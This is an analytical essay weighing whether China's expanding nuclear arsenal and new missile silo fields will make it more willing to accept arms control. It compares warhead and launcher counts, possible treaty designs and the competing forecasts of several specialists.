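# Will China's Nuclear Buildup Make It Readier to Accept Arms Control?

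## China's silo fields, its present arsenal and what arms control can limit

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and for decades afterwards kept one of the smallest arsenals among the recognised nuclear powers. Its arsenal has since grown from about 290 warheads in 2019 to about 620 (Zhang, 2026, *China’s Nuclear Buildup*). Since 2020 it has also built about 320 silos, underground shafts that hold and launch long-range missiles. Over the same years it has refused to accept any limit on the number of its weapons, arguing that the United States and Russia have far more.

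A country with a small arsenal has a reason to stay out of a treaty limiting numbers, since the treaty may make its inferiority permanent. Wu (2025), in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, points to the 1996 treaty against nuclear test explosions. By then the United States had conducted 1,050 tests and China 45, and the treaty froze that difference, which held back the reliability of Chinese warheads and the design of new ones. If weakness explains China's refusal to accept limits, growing strength should remove the reason for it. But a stronger country also has less to fear from a world without limits, and it may conclude that building works better than bargaining. Forecasts differ because China's growing strength can support either inference. The answer also depends on how strength is measured, because comparing warheads gives a very different result from comparing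 missile launchers.

### Warheads, launchers and the ability to strike back

A warhead is the part of a nuclear weapon that explodes. A launcher is the silo, missile-firing truck, submarine tube or, in most counts, bomber that launches it. The number of warheads can differ greatly from the number of launchers, because a launcher may be empty and some missiles carry several warheads that fly to separate targets. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can reach another continent, which in China's case chiefly means the mainland United States.

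Analysts count warheads in two ways. The stockpile includes every warhead available for military use, whether on a missile or in storage. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bomber bases, ready for use. Neither count includes warheads that are retired but not yet dismantled, so some published totals are higher because they add these.

Nuclear powers want above all a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. This capability depends on survivability, the likelihood that enough of the arsenal escapes destruction in a first strike. Counterforce, meaning weapons and plans for destroying an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used, threatens this capability directly. Missile defence adds to the threat because it is easier to intercept the few missiles that survive an attack than a full salvo. When two countries can each retaliate and neither can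 prevent the other from doing so, strategists call the situation mutual vulnerability.

A country can protect its missiles by driving them around on trucks, hiding them in tunnels or at sea, or giving an enemy too many targets. China's silo fields use the third method. Silos cannot move, and commercial satellites can find them, but an attacker who does not know which ones are loaded has to aim at them all. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that the United States has deployed roughly 1,370 warheads on ballistic missiles. Assigning two to each of the 320 new silos would take 640, nearly half of them. Kristensen and Korda do not think that China has put multiple-warhead missiles in these fields, so an attacker would use two warheads to destroy at most one.

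China also pledges not to use nuclear weapons unless another country has used them against it, a policy called no first use. A country that means this has to plan on being hit first, so survivability matters more to it than to a country that might strike early. The Pentagon believes that China is moving towards launch on warning, in which satellites and radars detect incoming missiles and China fires before they land. That would not in itself break the pledge, since the enemy would already have launched. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, find little evidence that the government has departed from no first use. But they add that Chinese officials have in the past privately reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if a conventional attack struck China's nuclear forces.

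### The force in 2026

China has never published the size of its arsenal. The most widely used figures come from Hans Kristensen, Matt Korda and their colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation in Washington. They work from satellite images, parade footage, official documents and the Pentagon's annual reports. They also write the SIPRI chapter and the regular estimate in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, so the figure of 620 warheads in both publications is a single estimate.

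| Chinese weapons, 2026 | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs in the three new northern silo fields (DF-31B) | 320 | 150 |
| ICBMs in other silos (DF-5) | 23 | 71 |
| Road-mobile ICBMs (DF-31A, DF-31AG, DF-41) | 132 | 188 |
| Road-mobile intermediate-range missiles (DF-26) | 300 | 100 |
| Submarine missiles (JL-3) | 72 | 72 |
| Bombers (H-6N) | 20 | 20 |
| Warheads for weapons not yet in service | – | 19 |
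| Total | 867 | 620 |

China's three silo fields have caused most of the alarm abroad. China began work on them in March 2020. The Yumen field, in Gansu province, has 120 silos across about 1,110 square kilometres. Hami, in eastern Xinjiang, has 110, and Yulin, near the city of Ordos, has 90. The silos are roughly three kilometres apart, and those at Yumen and Hami form an almost perfect triangular grid. All three fields are farther inland than nearly every other known Chinese ICBM base, beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles.

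The estimate is least certain about how many of these silos hold missiles. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial satellite companies and saw no widespread loading, although they accept that the images may have missed it. Some silos may not have worked for a time. American intelligence reports in early 2024 described lids that would not open properly, and that spring China put camouflage covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably to repair them.

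This uncertainty also affects the warhead total. Kristensen and colleagues cannot reproduce the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 from the forces they can observe unless they assign up to 160 warheads to the new silos. The 150 in the table is therefore partly an inference from the Pentagon's figure. Without those warheads, the count would be about 470, still far above the 2019 level. The starting point is uncertain too. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), from the Center for Global Security Research, cites Pentagon estimates of only 200 warheads in 2020 and 600 in 2024. The arsenal has almost certainly grown a great deal, but nobody outside China can state the rate with much confidence.

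China is also building about 30 silos in three mountainous areas in the east for the DF-5, an older liquid-fuelled missile. One version of the DF-5 carries up to five warheads. The work will increase the number of DF-5 silos from 18 to 48, but only a handful of the new ones appear complete.

By these estimates, the road-mobile ICBMs carry more warheads than the new silos. Most are DF-31A and DF-31AG missiles with one warhead each and the range to hit most of the continental United States. The 28 launchers for the newer DF-41 may carry up to three warheads each. The DF-26 is a regional weapon that can reach the American bases on Guam. It can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, and analysts assume only about a third of its launchers have a nuclear role.

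China has six missile submarines, which have 12 missiles each and are noisy by American and Russian standards. Their JL-3 missiles can hit the north-western part of the continental United States from waters off northern China, but not from the South China Sea. The H-6N bomber lacks intercontinental range, and only one air force unit is publicly known to have a nuclear mission.

Analysts think China stores nearly all of the 620 warheads apart from the missiles, in regional depots and a hardened central facility in the Qinling mountains, under the control of the Central Military Commission, the country's top military command. About 34 may be deployed, on land-based missiles during exercises and on submarines at sea. Kristensen and Korda base that number partly on private remarks by American officials and consider it quite uncertain.

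Their figures for the three largest nuclear powers in January 2026 look like this:

| | Stockpiled warheads | Deployed warheads | ICBM launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 |
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 324 |
| China | 620 | about 34 | 475 |

Whether China has reached parity, or rough equality, with the United States or Russia therefore depends on what is counted. China has about a sixth as many stockpiled warheads as the United States and a seventh as many as Russia. It has about 2 per cent as many deployed warheads as either. It already has more ICBM launchers than either country, though an unknown share of its silos may be empty. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) points out that even the more than 1,000 warheads the Pentagon projects for China by 2030 would be only about a quarter of either rival's present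 stockpile.

### What an agreement could cover

Arms control takes two broad forms. Capability limits restrict the number or type of weapons. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads until it expired in February 2026. Risk reduction measures, such as hotlines, advance notice of missile launches and talks about doctrine, do not limit weapons but are meant to make war by accident or misunderstanding less likely.

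A country can accept one form and reject the other, so the difference matters for judging China's conduct. China, Russia and the United States, whose presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, are to hold talks on risk reduction, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). A hotline agreement would be a real change, because China has been reluctant to discuss even such measures, but it would not limit the number of warheads. Wu traces that reluctance to the weaker party's wider habit of putting military buildup and secrecy ahead of reassuring its rivals. Having fewer weapons does not fully explain it, since a hotline would not lock in the relative size of any country's arsenal.

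Different capability limits disadvantage different countries. A freeze preserves the existing gap between the two sides. If the United States and China froze their stockpiles today, at 3,700 and 620 warheads, the American lead of 3,080 would last as long as the agreement did. China would give up its planned growth without the United States having to dismantle anything.

A common ceiling sets the same limit for all parties and first constrains the party with the most warheads. Under a ceiling of 1,000 stockpiled warheads, the United States would have to remove 2,700 and Russia 3,400, while China could add 380.

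Which country leads, however, depends on what the ceiling counts. A limit of 400 ICBM launchers would require no cuts by the United States or Russia, but China would have to give up 75. Under a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, the New START number, China could mount every warhead it owns and then build more than 900 others. (The United States could have 1,770 deployed warheads under that treaty because New START counted each bomber as one warhead and left out short-range weapons.) So a Chinese government seeking a favourable deal would have good reason to negotiate over warheads, and an American one to negotiate over launchers as well.

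Negotiators also have to be able to count what they limit. Satellites can photograph silos but not warheads stored in a mountain depot, so a cap on China's stockpile would need declarations and probably inspections. China's government has never disclosed even how many warheads it has. The DF-26 raises a smaller counting problem, because the two sides would have to decide whether to count all 300 launchers or only the hundred or so that analysts think have a nuclear role.

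### China's condition and three forecasts

*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office of China, 2025) says that the countries with the largest arsenals must first make deep, verifiable and legally binding cuts, and that all the other nuclear-weapon states should join disarmament negotiations when conditions are ripe.

This formula rules out a freeze at present levels, because a freeze would require no cuts. It could allow a common ceiling on warheads, but it does not specify how far the American and Russian arsenals must fall or what would make conditions ripe. Some of the conditions may have little to do with arsenal size. Zhao (2024) writes in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* that Chinese officials have been increasingly clear that China and the United States should stabilise their political relationship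 before they take on nuclear issues.

Specialists draw three different forecasts from these facts. Wu, who teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks Chinese strategists could come to see arms control as a shared interest, but only once they believe their forces would survive a first strike. Tong Zhao, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in the Foreign Affairs essay *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* that Beijing regards its approach as proven and sees little reason to change course. Zhang expects the extent of the buildup to depend heavily on the missile defences and counterforce weapons that Washington builds.

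## The view that a secure arsenal will make China readier to accept limits

The argument for this view is that a small nuclear force depends on secrecy, which arms control can weaken. If a country has 20 missiles and its enemy has found 15, the other five deter an attack because nobody outside the country knows where they are. An inspector's visit to their base, or a data exchange that named it, could give the enemy the remaining targets. The country therefore has good reason to refuse both, and to build more missiles before it tries to reassure anyone. With several hundred missiles of different kinds, it would run much less risk, because exposing one base would no longer endanger the whole force.

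China's past fits this description. According to Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, China could hardly have been sure that the very small arsenal it kept after acquiring long-range weapons in the 1980s would survive a nuclear strike. It relied instead on "quantitative ambiguity", leaving its enemies unsure how many weapons it had. Other countries have hidden weakness in the same way. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) quotes a 1932 paper in which the British Admiralty opposed arms inspections because they might reveal stocks of war material that had "dwindled to a dangerously low level".

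In *Engaging China in Nuclear Arms Control* (2014), the Russian arms control specialist Alexey Arbatov disputes part of this argument. He points out that a government can publish the size of its arsenal without giving locations, and that Washington or Moscow would in any case plan a disarming strike from their own intelligence. He is right about locations, but a total is of some use to an attacker because it shows whether the list of targets is complete. An enemy that has found 15 missiles will hesitate more if there may be 40 than if it knows there are 16. A published total would help an attacker much less against a force of several hundred.

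### Wu on tradition and nuclear learning

Wu (2025) gives the fullest version of the argument in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, an article in *International Security*. Wu objects to the assumption that arms control theory, which grew out of American and Soviet experience, applies everywhere. Washington and Moscow worried most about what the economist Thomas Schelling called "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which each side might strike first only because it believed the other was about to. Hotlines, launch notices and regular talks addressed that fear.

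China's experience was different. As Wu recounts, its leaders decided to pursue nuclear weapons in January 1955, after American nuclear threats during the Korean War. China faced further American threats in two crises over Taiwan and a Soviet threat during the 1969 border conflict. It lacked the forces for a first strike on either superpower, so its problem was how to retaliate at all. Chinese officials then concluded from the test-ban treaties that the superpowers used arms control to hold others back. The resulting tradition puts modernising China's forces first, ranks military capability above reassurance and risk reduction, and depends on a high level of secrecy.

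Wu thinks China's growth is now straining this tradition. The speed of the buildup has led foreign governments to ask where it will end and whether China's strategy is changing. Some of the new weapons could also cause a war by accident. An enemy could mistake a conventional DF-26 for a nuclear one. In summer 2021 China also reportedly twice tested a system that puts a warhead into low orbit for part of its flight, which shortens the warning time. American strategists have concluded that the United States must deter China and Russia at once, and are debating whether that requires a larger arsenal. If Washington deploys more warheads, Moscow will probably do the same. Secrecy and building more weapons, which once protected China, could therefore leave it facing larger forces.

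As a remedy, Wu proposes "nuclear learning", a change in what Chinese officials and strategists believe arms control is for. They would stop seeing it mainly as a way to restrain China and come to see a shared interest in preventing nuclear war and arms races. They could learn from the Cold War, the war in Ukraine and China's own experience. Much of the learning would happen in unofficial dialogues, which include either officials and outside experts (Track 1.5) or only non-officials (Track 2). Since the mid-1980s such meetings have trained young Chinese scholars and let officers of the missile force observe international discussions before any formal negotiation. The Pentagon stopped supporting the Track 1.5 meetings in 2019 because official talks had made no progress, but exchanges have slowly resumed since the pandemic. In November 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative reported that its experts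 and former senior American officials had met Chinese counterparts in Beijing to discuss preventing accidental or unauthorised nuclear use.

Wu writes that Beijing "needs to" change its beliefs, which is advice rather than a prediction that a stronger China will sign treaties. Wu treats confidence that China's forces would survive a first strike as necessary for that change, but leaves open whether it would be enough. Wu also reports a wide consensus that limits on the weapons themselves are unrealistic at present, because China's capabilities still fall far short of American and Russian ones. In Wu's account, much of the change also depends on Washington, which would have to restrain its offensive and defensive programmes, accept mutual vulnerability and help China gain confidence in its ability to retaliate, but Wu thinks American politics is moving the other way.

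Wu's earlier article in Chinese, *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, went further, judging that China might soon find it hard to stay out of arms control altogether. Wu cited China's growing military power, its large-scale modernisation and increasing foreign pressure on it to take part. A country can join talks under such pressure while still doubting that its weapons would survive an attack. Wu also treats arms control as a way to limit an opponent and steer competition towards one's own strengths, which becomes more practical once a country has weapons worth bargaining over.

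Robert Rust, a China analyst at the American advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, takes a more hopeful view of the same evidence. In *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, Rust (2025) writes that the window for negotiating with China "might actually be opening", in reply to American advocates of talks who fear it is closing. Rust paraphrases Wu as arguing that the expansion *will force* China to accept the importance of risk reduction, which is firmer than Wu's own statement of what Beijing needs to do. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* is more careful, and attributes to Wu the claim that China "might be about to enter" a new era.

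Even so, Rust does not expect a dramatic breakthrough soon and regards the additional warheads as bad for peace in themselves. Rust also sees little sense in asking China to join a three-way treaty, since China is unlikely ever to field as many as the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed. Rust instead sees an opening for risk reduction, but only if the United States acknowledges mutual vulnerability and its political relationship with China becomes steadier. Rust and Wu therefore differ mainly over how soon attitudes might change.

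### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman, two American political scientists, offer a way to check the reasoning. Arms races are expensive, so rivals should be able to save money by agreeing on the outcome that a race would produce. Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals rarely do this because inspectors who check for cheating also see things that would help an enemy in a war. Fear of cheating does not explain the rarity of such agreements, because a state could in principle admit enough inspectors to make cheating obvious.

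Their model has two states. One of them could build new weapons and the other wants to know whether it is doing so. In each period the first state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to invest in arms, at a cost *k*. The investment succeeds with probability λ, and everyone then sees the result. If it fails, the other state still detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when the first state admits inspectors. Both states discount the future by a factor δ, a number below 1. In slightly simplified notation, a deal can deter secret cheating if

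δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here *S* is the total value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and it is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is how much better off the cheating state would be if newly armed than if caught and punished. The left side is the reward a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain from cheating, minus the cost of cheating. Solving for τ gives the minimum chance of detection that a deal requires.

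Monitoring must also be safe for the state that accepts it. Let *W*(τ) be the monitoring state's payoff from attacking or building up after the other has opened itself to that degree. Let *N* be the first state's payoff once newly armed, and *C* its payoff if there is no deal. The condition is then

1 + δ*W*(τ) + δ[λ*N* + (1 − λ)*C*] − *k* ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Each period of peace is worth 1, so the right side is the total value of lasting peace. The left side adds the value of the current period, what the monitoring state could gain by exploiting its new knowledge, and what the other state could gain by expelling the inspectors and building. If the sum exceeds the value of peace, one state will do better by breaking the deal. The faster *W* rises with τ, the less monitoring a state can safely allow. When satellites and spies cannot detect enough by themselves, a deal is possible only if the most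 monitoring a state can safely allow is at least the minimum needed to deter cheating.

A larger arsenal should help with both conditions. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of 100 weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a violation would change the balance less. By the same logic, 50 hidden warheads matter less above a cap of 1,000 than above a cap of 300, so *G* falls. If, for illustration, δ is 0.9, λ is 0.2, *k* is 0.1 and *S* is 2, reducing *G* from 6 to 4 lowers the necessary chance of detection per period from 43 to 18 per cent. What inspectors learn is also less useful to an attacker when the force can survive a strike, so *W* rises more slowly and the safe maximum goes up.

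Other effects of a buildup make a deal harder to reach. A country with busy warhead factories and spare silos can add to its forces quickly, which raises λ. If *G* stays at 6 in the same example, doubling λ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the necessary chance of detection from 16 to 43 per cent. A larger Chinese arsenal would also lower what the United States could expect from a conflict and raise what China could expect, and the model does not determine the net effect of these changes. The model supports the claim that a country with a survivable force can tolerate more openness, but it does not show that every addition to an arsenal makes agreement easier.

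China's new silos, too, still depend on secrecy about which of them are loaded. If about 150 hold missiles, as Kristensen and colleagues assume, an attacker that learned from inspections which ones they were would need 300 warheads instead of 640. China could more safely declare only the total number of missiles in the fields, because an attacker would still have to target every silo. The silos have therefore reduced the danger of a general declaration but not of detailed inspections.

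Coe and Vaynman support the model with cases from three periods. In the 1990s Iraq blocked inspectors from Saddam Hussein's palaces and from the office that ran his security. Iraq had ended its weapons programmes by 1996, but the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the inspectors could have revealed how he was protected. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies, which would have required inspections. American and Soviet negotiators first limited missiles in fixed silos, which satellites could see, and agreed to limit mobile ones only after designing inspections that exposed fewer secrets.

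These cases are good evidence that the trade-off can block agreements, but weaker evidence that a growing arsenal removes it. With the mobile missiles, the obstacle shrank because negotiators redesigned the inspections and Soviet leaders decided that their military had exaggerated the danger. Coe and Vaynman also expect the trade-off to be worse for closed states, where the government conceals much else and the military runs the sites that inspectors would visit. China is such a state, and adding warheads will not make it more open.

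### Frozen inferiority and the forecasts of 2012 and 2014

A second argument leads to a similar forecast but depends on the relative size of the arsenals. Since a freeze locks in the weaker side's inferiority, that side has reason to wait until it is stronger. Each year of waiting has improved the terms China would get from a freeze. A freeze in 2019 would have held China to about 290 warheads, and one today would hold it to about 620. If the Pentagon's projection is right, a freeze in 2030 would hold it to more than 1,000.

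If this argument is right, China would refuse a freeze throughout its buildup and become interested when it no longer expected to gain by waiting. Its refusals since 2019 are consistent with this argument but are little evidence for it, because a country that never intended to accept limits would also have refused. It is also much less certain than in Wu's account when China's attitude should change. China might feel sure of its ability to retaliate while it still has far fewer warheads than the United States, but if it objects to inferiority itself, it may need parity in stockpiled warheads or a treaty that promises parity.

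Two earlier forecasts focused on this question of equality. In *Nuclear Parity with China?* (2012), written at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, Michael Wheeler suggested that bringing China into multilateral arms control may well require "formal numerical nuclear parity". He expected the gap to narrow slowly, as the United States reduced its forces and China added to its own. He thought a Chinese "sprint to parity" highly unlikely, since it would alarm China's neighbours and Russia, compete with other military spending and undercut China's claim to keep only a minimal force.

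Wheeler was much less sure that parity would lead China to negotiate. Wheeler imagined that the United States and Russia had cut their arsenals to about China's level, while world politics was otherwise unchanged. By its own stated terms, China should then negotiate. Wheeler suspected that many Chinese leaders would still hesitate, because they believed that strong countries use arms control to manipulate weak ones. These leaders measured strength by economic and political power as well as weapons. They would also remember that Washington had withdrawn from the treaty limiting missile defences. Wheeler reconstructed their views from interviews and Chinese writings that other scholars had gathered, and disclaimed any attempt to forecast. But if the reconstruction is right, China's distrust could persist even after the gap in arsenals that helped to cause it has closed.

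In 2010 the United States disclosed a stockpile of some 5,000 warheads, and the following year a retired American general put China's at about 300, a ratio of roughly 17 to 1. The ratio has since fallen to about 6 to 1. China's stockpile has grown faster than Wheeler expected but is still far from parity, and China has yet to accept a limit.

Arbatov was more optimistic about a treaty, provided that both sides made concessions. He predicted that China would never sign one that locked in American numerical superiority, and would ignore appeals to join as a gesture of goodwill. But he thought it might accept limits step by step if the United States stopped expanding its missile defences in the Asia-Pacific and restricted its long-range conventional weapons. To avoid unequal totals, he proposed an equal ceiling of perhaps 400 to 500 land-based ballistic missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres,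 whether nuclear or conventional. At the time the United States had 420 to 450 such missiles and China about 480, so both could have kept most or all of theirs. The United States would also have kept its large lead in submarines and bombers, while China would have gained recognition as an equal.

The buildup has spoiled that bargain. China now has 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles and 300 for the DF-26. Even if its shorter-range missiles were not counted, a ceiling of 500 launchers would require China to give up 275, while the United States, with 400, would give up none. Growth has brought China closer to an equal limit on warheads but further from one on land-based missiles. Anyone who predicts that strength will make China readier to accept limits therefore has to specify which weapons the limits would cover.

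### Whether confidence can arrive

American forces are also improving, so China might never feel secure enough for Wu's argument to apply. Wu concedes that Chinese nuclear specialists still worry about whether the arsenal could survive an attack in the future, despite its growth. In *How Can the U.S. Engage China in Arms Control?* (2026), the Chinese scholar Tianjiao Jiang describes more of their worries. Artificial intelligence could help the United States find mobile launchers by searching satellite images and electronic signals, cyberattacks could disrupt Chinese launches, and better missile defences could stop some of the surviving missiles. Jiang describes the silos as a way to gain time, because China cannot quickly build many quiet submarines.

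China's arsenal becomes harder to destroy as it grows. An attack that destroyed 90 per cent of the 290 warheads China had in 2019 would have left 29. To leave only 29 today, an attacker would have to destroy more than 95 per cent. If China had 1,000 warheads, the figure would be about 97 per cent. This calculation overstates how many warheads China could fire back, because it stores nearly all of them apart from its missiles. But an American president would need to be almost certain of success before attacking, because a few surviving warheads could destroy several cities. China can therefore deter an attack well before its own planners feel secure.

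But Wu's argument concerns what those planners believe, which the United States can influence by what it says and builds. Jiang argues that China sees acknowledgement of mutual vulnerability as the main issue. Without it, Chinese officials fear that the United States could use greater transparency to threaten China or to plan a decapitation strike, an attack on its leadership and command system. Jiang suggested that the American and Chinese presidents reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, to recognise indirectly that each country could destroy the other. The presidents of China, Russia and the United States endorsed that statement in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to the Arms Control Association. But all five recognised nuclear powers had already endorsed it in January 2022, and it doesn't commit any of them to building fewer interceptors or missiles.

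The objection weakens the forecast but doesn't refute it. More warheads can make a successful first strike implausible even as American technology improves, but Chinese strategists may keep preparing for the next improvement. No arsenal will be large enough for them if they want certainty.

### Risk reduction and limits on weapons

The argument is much stronger for risk reduction than for capability limits, because risk reduction would expose less and require China to give up less.

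| Measure | What China would disclose | What a larger, more survivable force changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Nothing about its weapons | Little, since a hotline was never a danger to the force |
| Launch notices | The timing of missile launches | A little, as China has less need to hide routine activity |
| Declared total of warheads | The size of its arsenal | A good deal, because a large total gives an attacker less help |
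| Limit on silos | Little that satellites cannot already see | China has more to trade, but also more to give up |
| Cap on stockpiled warheads, with inspections | Depots and perhaps the location of loaded missiles | Some of the danger falls, but China must still accept a number |

Greater survivability would do most to make China willing to declare its warhead total. It explains less about China's reluctance to accept hotlines, which it could have done safely even with a small force. Wu's emphasis on inherited beliefs is a more convincing explanation for that reluctance than the military logic. If those beliefs are the obstacle, a larger arsenal makes a change of mind possible, but dialogue has to bring it about. There are small signs of movement. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in August 2026, Jiang (2026) called for talks among the three largest nuclear powers to increase transparency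 and reduce the risk of miscalculation. In November, the three governments announced a risk-reduction dialogue, the kind of step one would expect from Wu's argument, although the announcement does not connect it to China's confidence in its arsenal.

To accept capability limits, China would have to be confident in its forces both now and under a treaty's future terms, agree to a number that did not lock it into an inferior position, and allow enough monitoring to satisfy Washington. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, sees little prospect of immediate arms control agreements, though he recommends transparency and restraint measures. A ceiling on silos would need the least intrusive monitoring, but it would leave out China's road-mobile missiles. If Washington insisted on counting those too, the ceiling would constrain China before the United States, because China has more intercontinental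 launchers in total. A ceiling on warheads would suit China better, but would require it to open the depots it has kept most secret.

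## The view that a larger arsenal gives China less reason to bargain

Wu assumes China is building weapons to make sure it could retaliate after an attack, so confidence in its forces might one day free it to negotiate. Tong Zhao thinks Xi Jinping also expects a larger arsenal to make the United States treat China as an equal and stop working against its government. If American policy then softens, Xi has no reason to trade away weapons that seem to have caused the change.

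### The case for a political motive

Many American and Chinese experts explain the buildup as a response to American missile defences, accurate weapons and surveillance satellites. Zhao, in the 2024 Carnegie report, agrees that these influenced Chinese planning but doubts that they were the main cause. China did not greatly enlarge its arsenal after Ronald Reagan announced a missile defence programme in 1983, or after George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the treaty limiting such defences in 2002. American forces have improved gradually since then, while China began building three silo fields at almost the same time. Silos are also an expensive response to missile defence. China could instead have invested in manoeuvring missiles, decoys, or launching from directions that American radars cover badly. Russia has the same worry and developed new kinds of delivery system, though Zhao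 grants that New START and Russia's already large arsenal help to explain that choice.

Zhao also notes that shortly before foreign researchers found the silos in 2021, senior Chinese specialists, some of them military, were arguing that China's deterrent was still largely credible. After the discovery, state media dismissed the silos as windmills, and officials denied any significant expansion. Zhao argues that if American weapons had caused the expansion, the government would have had every reason to say so and put pressure on Washington.

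Some of this evidence is weak. A government that relies on secrecy would probably deny a buildup whatever its motive. Zhao accepts that silos help against a disarming first strike, which is the danger that concerns Wu. China was also much poorer in 1983 and 2002, and could not have built so quickly. The specialists' surprise is harder to dismiss. They had spent their careers studying whether the deterrent would survive, and they saw no need for hundreds of new missiles. Somebody above them either wanted the missiles for another purpose or was much more worried about the deterrent's survival than they were.

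Xi's recorded remarks suggest another, political purpose. In December 2012, soon after taking power, he told senior officers of the missile force to make it "powerful", a word that earlier leaders had rarely used about it. Sun Mingfu, a professor at the force's command college, later wrote that Xi had listed the political and diplomatic roles of nuclear weapons before the military one, and had praised Russia for prioritizing its nuclear forces while its economy was declining. At the end of 2015 Xi made the missile force a full military service, the Rocket Force, and told it to improve its "strategic counterbalance" capabilities. Officials have not defined that phrase, but Zhao takes it to mean using visible strength in peacetime to make a stronger rival more careful.

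In March 2021 Xi ordered the armed forces to speed up. The Foreign Affairs essay links the order to the first Trump administration's attacks on China's political system during the pandemic, which had made Chinese leaders more anxious about the security of their rule.

Mao Zedong reasoned similarly in 1964, when China could either test its first nuclear device as soon as the device was ready or wait until it was closer to having usable weapons. Waiting looked safer, because a test would alert China's enemies before China could retaliate. Mao chose to test early because he thought the main role of nuclear weapons was to "scare people". Zhao sees the same hurry in the choice of silos, which China can build much faster than submarines or bombers. But the motive remains uncertain, because Jiang's view of the silos as a military stopgap would also explain the hurry.

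### What Chinese leaders mean by strategic stability

American officials use "strategic stability" to describe a nuclear relationship in which neither country gains by striking first in a crisis and neither feels driven into an arms race. Many Chinese nuclear experts accept this definition, but Zhao reports that China's political leaders never have. They use the term to mean that the whole relationship is stable. In their view, that requires the United States to accept the legitimacy of China's political system, coexist peacefully with China and respect its "core interests". The official list of these interests, published in 2011, includes national reunification (which means Taiwan), the political system and the conditions for economic development.

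The two governments can therefore agree to discuss strategic stability and mean different things by the term. After Xi and President Biden met by video in November 2021, the White House said they had agreed to begin such a discussion. Official talks had made little progress by July 2024, when China suspended them over American arms sales to Taiwan.

An American negotiator who wants limits on warheads would thus have to offer something outside the nuclear field. Chinese officials have suggested that American criticism of human rights in China and American controls on technology exports violate China's core interests, but they have not specified what Washington should do. No president could bind Congress or later presidents to a promise on either issue. Washington would also worry that if China could win acceptance of its political system by building warheads, North Korea might expect the same.

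A political goal also makes it difficult to know when China has enough warheads, because planners can estimate how many would survive an attack but have no comparable way to estimate how many would earn respect. Zhao adds that military aims complicate this judgment too. Chinese strategists increasingly want to be able to answer a limited American nuclear strike, for instance in a war over Taiwan, with a limited strike of their own, and the forces they need for that depend on the details of American plans. Zhao had already warned in *Why the United States Should Discuss Mutual Nuclear Vulnerability with China* (2022) that this ambition would make the competition harder to contain.

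Even so, Zhao does not predict that China will keep building indefinitely. He finds no evidence in senior leaders' statements that they aim to match the United States in warheads or launchers. Sun wrote that China could make a strong enemy hesitate without matching its numbers, and General Xu Qiliang, then a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, spoke in 2022 of "selective development". Zhao infers that Chinese leaders probably decide one step at a time, so the final size of the arsenal is still undecided. China has also stopped a buildup before. Zhang notes that it built its force of the 1980s against the Soviet Union and came to judge it sufficient.

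### American caution as proof that strength works

In 2024 Zhao expected the buildup to backfire. It would alarm Washington, which would toughen its policies, and Chinese leaders would conclude from this hostility that they needed still more weapons.

In a May 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, Zhao instead argues that Washington has handled Taiwan and other core Chinese interests more cautiously, particularly since Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, and has sought a steadier relationship through business deals. According to Zhao, the Chinese government considers this "proof of concept" for its buildup. The American interventions in Venezuela and Iran in 2026 strengthened that belief, because many Chinese strategists think Washington intervenes against militarily weak adversaries.

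Cronin and Tsujihiro (2026), in *The Trump–Xi Summit's Nuclear Shadow Over Asia*, similarly attribute Xi's confidence when he received Trump in Beijing that month to a conviction that time favours China. But they too are interpreting Chinese thinking from outside. Zhao's essay quotes no Chinese official or document to show that Beijing attributes American caution to its warheads, and it mentions other possible causes. One is that American officials increasingly regard Taiwan and the South China Sea as economically important but not strategically essential. Another is the growth of China's conventional forces, which Beijing believes are beginning to outpace American ones in East Asia. If Xi credits these other causes, he would give up less by accepting limits on warheads.

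However, Chinese leaders may never separate the effect of their buildup from the other reasons Washington became more careful. A Chinese official has little to gain by arguing that the buildup had no effect.

A more serious difficulty is that Zhao expects China to keep building whether Washington turns hostile or cautious. That is possible, since leaders who already believe in strength can see either reaction as support for that belief. But then American behaviour cannot show whether Zhao is right. A better test is whether China accepts any limits once it has gained some of the respect it wants.

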